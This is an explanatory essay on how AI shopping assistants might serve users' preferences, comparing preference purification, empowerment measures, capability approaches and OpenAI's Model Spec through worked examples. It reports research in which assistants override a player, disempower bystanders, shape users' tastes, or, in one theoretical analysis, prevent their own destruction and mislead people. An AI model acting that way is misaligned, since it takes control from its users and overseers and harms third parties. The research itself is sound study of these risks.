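Now suppose that the assistant influences Mina's choices, and that preselecting either snack raises its chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points. Without preselection, she would choose the apple 55% of the time across equal numbers of midday and afternoon orders. The assistant therefore preselects the apple, and she takes it 75% of the time. A new model trained on those orders would estimate that she strongly prefers apples. If the first batch of records had come mostly from afternoons, the assistant would have preselected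 chocolate, she would have taken it 65% of the time, and the new model would have estimated a strong preference for chocolate.

The developer can correct for this by recording what the assistant preselected and occasionally varying it at random. Suppose 75% of customers take the apple when the assistant preselects it and 35% take it when the assistant preselects chocolate. By Goldin and Reck's method, 35% would choose the apple either way, 25% would choose chocolate either way, and 40% follow the preselection. Of those who choose consistently, 58% favour the apple. The preferences of the other 40% remain unknown.

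Randomly varying the screen shows its effect on today's order, but it can't undo a lasting change in taste. After a year of chocolate, Mina may like chocolate more. Her recent choices are then consistent with each other, and if the developer has dropped the older records, P* ranks chocolate higher. She isn't mistaken about anything, so purification has nothing to correct. Sugden's responsible agent would accept her new taste as her own. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system could become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". A capability standard gives the developer a reason to investigate, because it takes into account whether Mina had a fair chance to form a different taste. It still needs a way to distinguish a taste that the assistant imposed from one it helped her discover.

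Some evidence suggests that assistants affect people in ways that matter more than snack choices. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports what it calls the first large-scale evidence that conversations with AI assistants have real potential to disempower their users. It concludes that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's long-term power to act. It also calls for user interviews and studies that follow people over several conversations, which would be needed to find out whether such effects build up.

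### Measuring how much control a person has

Some researchers train assistants to increase people's control over their surroundings, without inferring what people want. They measure this control as empowerment, a quantity that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the technical measure most similar to opportunity.

For a person in situation *s*, who can take an action *A* that leads to a later situation *S*′, empowerment is

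E(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*).

*H* measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is before anyone knows what the person does, and the second is how uncertain it remains once they know. The difference, called mutual information, is how much her action determines the outcome. The maximum is taken over all the ways she might choose her actions, so it doesn't depend on her actual habits.

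If Mina has one button that brings an apple and another that brings chocolate, her empowerment is 1 bit. Four buttons for four different snacks would give her 2 bits. With two buttons, her empowerment falls to 0.53 bits if the courier brings the wrong snack 10% of the time. If he brings the wrong snack half the time, it falls to zero, although both snacks are still on the menu.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) were the first to test the idea with human users, in *AvE*. They illustrate it with a robot that controls several doors. The robot adds nothing to a person's empowerment by opening a door too small for her or a second door to a room she can already enter.

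In their first experiment, a simulated person on a grid was trying to reach a goal, but heavy blocks surrounded her on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks and couldn't see the goal. Du and colleagues compared an assistant that increased her empowerment with others that tried to work out where she was going, over 100 trials each:

| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
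|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant inferred the goal faster when it had a short, correct list of possibilities. When it guessed wrong, it sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, and both stayed there until time ran out.

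In the second experiment, 20 people played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 50 rounds with an ordinary AI copilot and 50 with one also rewarded for empowerment. Neither copilot could see the flags. True empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot. They also felt that the empowerment copilot made the game easier, though it didn't clearly improve their sense of control.

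When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because hovering keeps more options open than landing. Similarly, an assistant that gave too much weight to keeping Mina's options open might never let her check out.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach practical in more complicated settings by measuring what they call effective empowerment:

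E = 𝔼[Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> *I*(*a*<sub>t</sub>; *s*<sup>+</sup> | *s*<sub>t</sub>)].

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the person's action at time *t*, *s*<sup>+</sup> is a situation at a random later time, and γ, which is less than one, gives less weight to the distant future. The formula has no maximum because it uses the person's actual behaviour. They prove that when the horizon is long enough, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average level of success across a person's possible goals. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular goal.

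Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant's partner was a simulated cook trained by imitation. In the most cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with the empowerment method, 39 when the assistant inferred its partner's reward, and 69 when it moved at random. The method also scored highest in the other two kitchens. The researchers did not test it on people, and they describe a case where it could go badly wrong. Having a child limits the kinds of holiday a couple can take, so an assistant that tries to preserve their options might discourage them from having one.

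### Programmers and bystanders

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that complete a programmer's code. Predictable code reveals little about where a program is going, so typing it gives the programmer little control. The researchers therefore trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop at a real decision. For each piece of code in the training data, a language model estimates the probability of each possible continuation, and the assistant learns to produce the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold.

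In simulations, another AI model played the programmer on 554 problems. Assistants trained this way raised its success rate by an average of 192% compared with a standard training method. In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a programming problem with the new assistant and with an untrained one that kept its suggestions short:

| | Empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
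| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

When asked which assistant they would enjoy using more, 78% of the programmers chose the new one. This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less. It is weaker evidence about empowerment, because the new assistant's suggestions were about half as long, and a simpler rule for keeping them short might have pleased people too.

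What the assistant does also depends on the threshold. In the simulations it was about 80%, so a shopping assistant built on the same principle would add milk that Mina buys 95% of the time but let her choose her afternoon snack. In the study with people it was about 6%, which would let the assistant choose the snack at any hour. Predictability is also a poor guide to which decisions can safely be left to a machine. Asha always turns down the evening class, so an assistant that took over her predictable decisions would turn it down for her.

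Giving one person more control can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, an assistant and a bystander on small grids with movable boxes. In 27% to 96% of the 400 layouts they generated, depending on the assistant's aim and abilities, the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than when the assistant acted at random.

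The highest and lowest rates of bystander disempowerment both came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, apparently because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27%, because it expected the bystander to move. Bystanders also lost out when the assistant did nothing to them. In some layouts the bystander began behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

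Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Mina's neighbours are among the bystanders affected by her assistant. If it reserves every evening delivery slot in case she wants one, they will find it harder to place their orders.

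### Why a measure of control differs from Sugden's test

Sugden would not say whether replacing the cafeteria's cake with soup gives Joe more opportunity or less. Empowerment can be used to compare any two menus because it assigns each one a number. These two menus have equal empowerment. But if the cafeteria replaces the cake with three kinds of soup, Joe's empowerment rises, even if he hates soup. The result also depends on whether the programmer counts the three soups as different outcomes, and the same judgement about similarity is what makes it hard to count options.

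Effective empowerment is further from Sugden's idea, because it depends on what people usually do. Asha always refuses the class, so her decision carries no information about what will happen, and her effective empowerment over it is zero whether the college keeps the class open or closes it. Mina's effective empowerment over her snack is 0.72 bits at midday and 0.88 bits in late afternoon, when her choice is harder to predict. An assistant could raise both figures to 1 bit by getting her to choose each snack half the time, without giving her any new options.

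The original measure avoids this problem, but it assumes that people can use every option they have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure inspired by Sen's capability approach that drops this assumption. They list the goals a person might conceivably have and estimate *C*<sub>g</sub>, the chance that she would achieve goal *g* if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

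*I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> *C*<sub>g</sub><sup>ζ</sup>,

where ζ is greater than one, so that a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones. They suggest setting it at 2. Asha's power now includes the class, since she could attend if she wanted to, but only to the extent that she really could. If her husband would stop her, *C*<sub>g</sub> is low.

This measure gives an assistant a reason not to overwhelm people with options. Suppose Mina picks the snack she wants 95% of the time from a menu of two and makes more mistakes as the menu grows. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the best menu has about 18 snacks. That is better than the unlimited menu that ordinary empowerment favours, but she would still get the snack she wanted only about 53% of the time. An assistant using the measure would also check unusual orders. In one of their examples, a person gives the wrong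 command 10% of the time, and the assistant does best to ask for confirmation once.

Sugden takes the distribution of resources as given, whereas Heitzig and Potham build a strong aversion to inequality into their formula. At one setting, if eight people begin with the same power, no gain to seven of them could make up for taking away the eighth person's last choice between two options. Their analysis also predicts behaviour that few users would welcome. An assistant that increases its user's power would usually let her pause it but prevent her from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive her of its help. It might also mislead people about one another if this helped them achieve more. The work is entirely theoretical so far, and Heitzig and Potham ask others to look for faults in it.

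Even a perfect measure of one person's control couldn't replace Sugden's test, because adding up individual scores doesn't show whether the rules block a trade that a group of people might all want.

### Moving beyond preferences

Other proposals openly make judgements about what matters. Heitzig and Potham mention an account of AI ethics by Alex John London and Hoda Heidari that relies on a list of fundamental capabilities. They object that such a list is hard to compile and that an assistant would need a deep understanding of what people's situations mean to them. Their own measure requires less of this understanding, but somebody still has to decide which goals to include.

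*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a ranking of options omits the reasons behind it. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or under pressure from her family, and her choices would look the same. Economists have tried to solve this by excluding some choices or correcting others, but the paper argues that this requires ideas from outside the theory about what is good for people. This is a fair objection to purification. It is less damaging to Bernheim's test, which relies on evidence of misunderstanding, although his decision to count only such mistakes is also a value judgement.

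Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value". These would represent what a person values, why she values it and how her values support one another, and would separate values from fads, addictions and mere tastes. In one of their examples, an assistant that is asked about health works out that the user wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. Their project also covers companies, markets and governments, since an assistant that serves its owner perfectly can still do harm if the owner's incentives are bad.

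This could help with Mina if she picks apples because she wants to stay well for her children and picks chocolate only because she sees an advertisement for it every afternoon. But she may also have a good reason for choosing chocolate, such as wanting something to look forward to at the end of a dull day. The assistant would then understand both choices better but still not know which snack to order. Treating tastes as a distraction from values is also risky, because taste is most of what matters when people buy snacks. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

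Ruan's proposal is closer to the capability approach. Ruan defines a system's value as how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. That value also depends on who benefits, and beyond certain critical thresholds a gain in one area can't make up for a loss in another. Twenty minutes saved on shopping therefore couldn't compensate Mina for going hungry at the end of the month. Ruan deliberately offers no formula, because people should first settle who counts, which capabilities matter and who has the authority to decide. The comparison with life without the system is useful for an assistant that shapes its users' tastes, because a developer could look for changes by withholding personalised suggestions from some customers for a year.

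In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The description includes what models should do when instructions don't settle the matter. OpenAI describes the first value as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer.

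The first value resembles purification, since the model has to look past the literal instruction to what the person wants. The fourth is close to a capability standard. But under the Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Sen and Nussbaum would leave the setting of boundaries to public discussion or a constitution.

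Mina's two sets of orders are the kind of context an assistant might remember, and both show something about what matters to her, but the five values don't determine which orders it should follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the update.

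### Should an assistant combine the standards?

The four rules often apply to different parts of the same shopping trip, which is the best reason to combine them. Mina's assistant could order the oat milk because her choices agree, ask about the twelve kilos of bananas because they are probably a mistake, keep both snacks easy to choose, and warn her when her food money is running low. These steps don't conflict. Because she left the snack undecided, it could send both an apple and a chocolate bar, which costs a little more but lets her decide when she is about to eat.

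The experiments also give some support to mixed methods. Du and colleagues noticed that when their goal-inferring assistant got stuck, switching to empowerment would have moved the block off the goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to the goals a person seems to have, but still some weight to other goals in case the assistant is wrong or the person changes their mind.

Choosing a standard is difficult when two rules apply to the same decision. Suppose Mina asks the assistant at midday to hide chocolate after three o'clock, then at five asks it to show her the chocolate. Her instructions conflict, so P* does not rank hiding the chocolate against showing it. Under purification, the answer depends on which instruction the developer considers a mistake. The opportunity rule favours showing it, unless the developer has made an exception for people who ask for restrictions. A capability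 standard might favour whichever request she had thought about more carefully, if the assistant could tell which one that was. The developer has to decide which rule takes priority, and that decision would affect Mina more than any single rule would.

Several standards also make it easier for a company to justify whatever is profitable. If chocolate earns the shop more than apples, the company can justify offering it by appealing to Mina's freedom when she wants chocolate, and to her "real" preferences when she has asked for it to be hidden. This would be harder if the company had to publish the standards' order of priority in advance and record which rule the assistant used each time.

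Combining the standards into a single score would be worse, because somebody would have to choose the weights and users could not easily see how those weights affected the result. Too much weight on empowerment made the lander hover. Yang and colleagues found no objective basis for weighting a user against a bystander. With separate rules, Mina can see that the assistant hid the chocolate because she asked it to, and she can tell it to stop.
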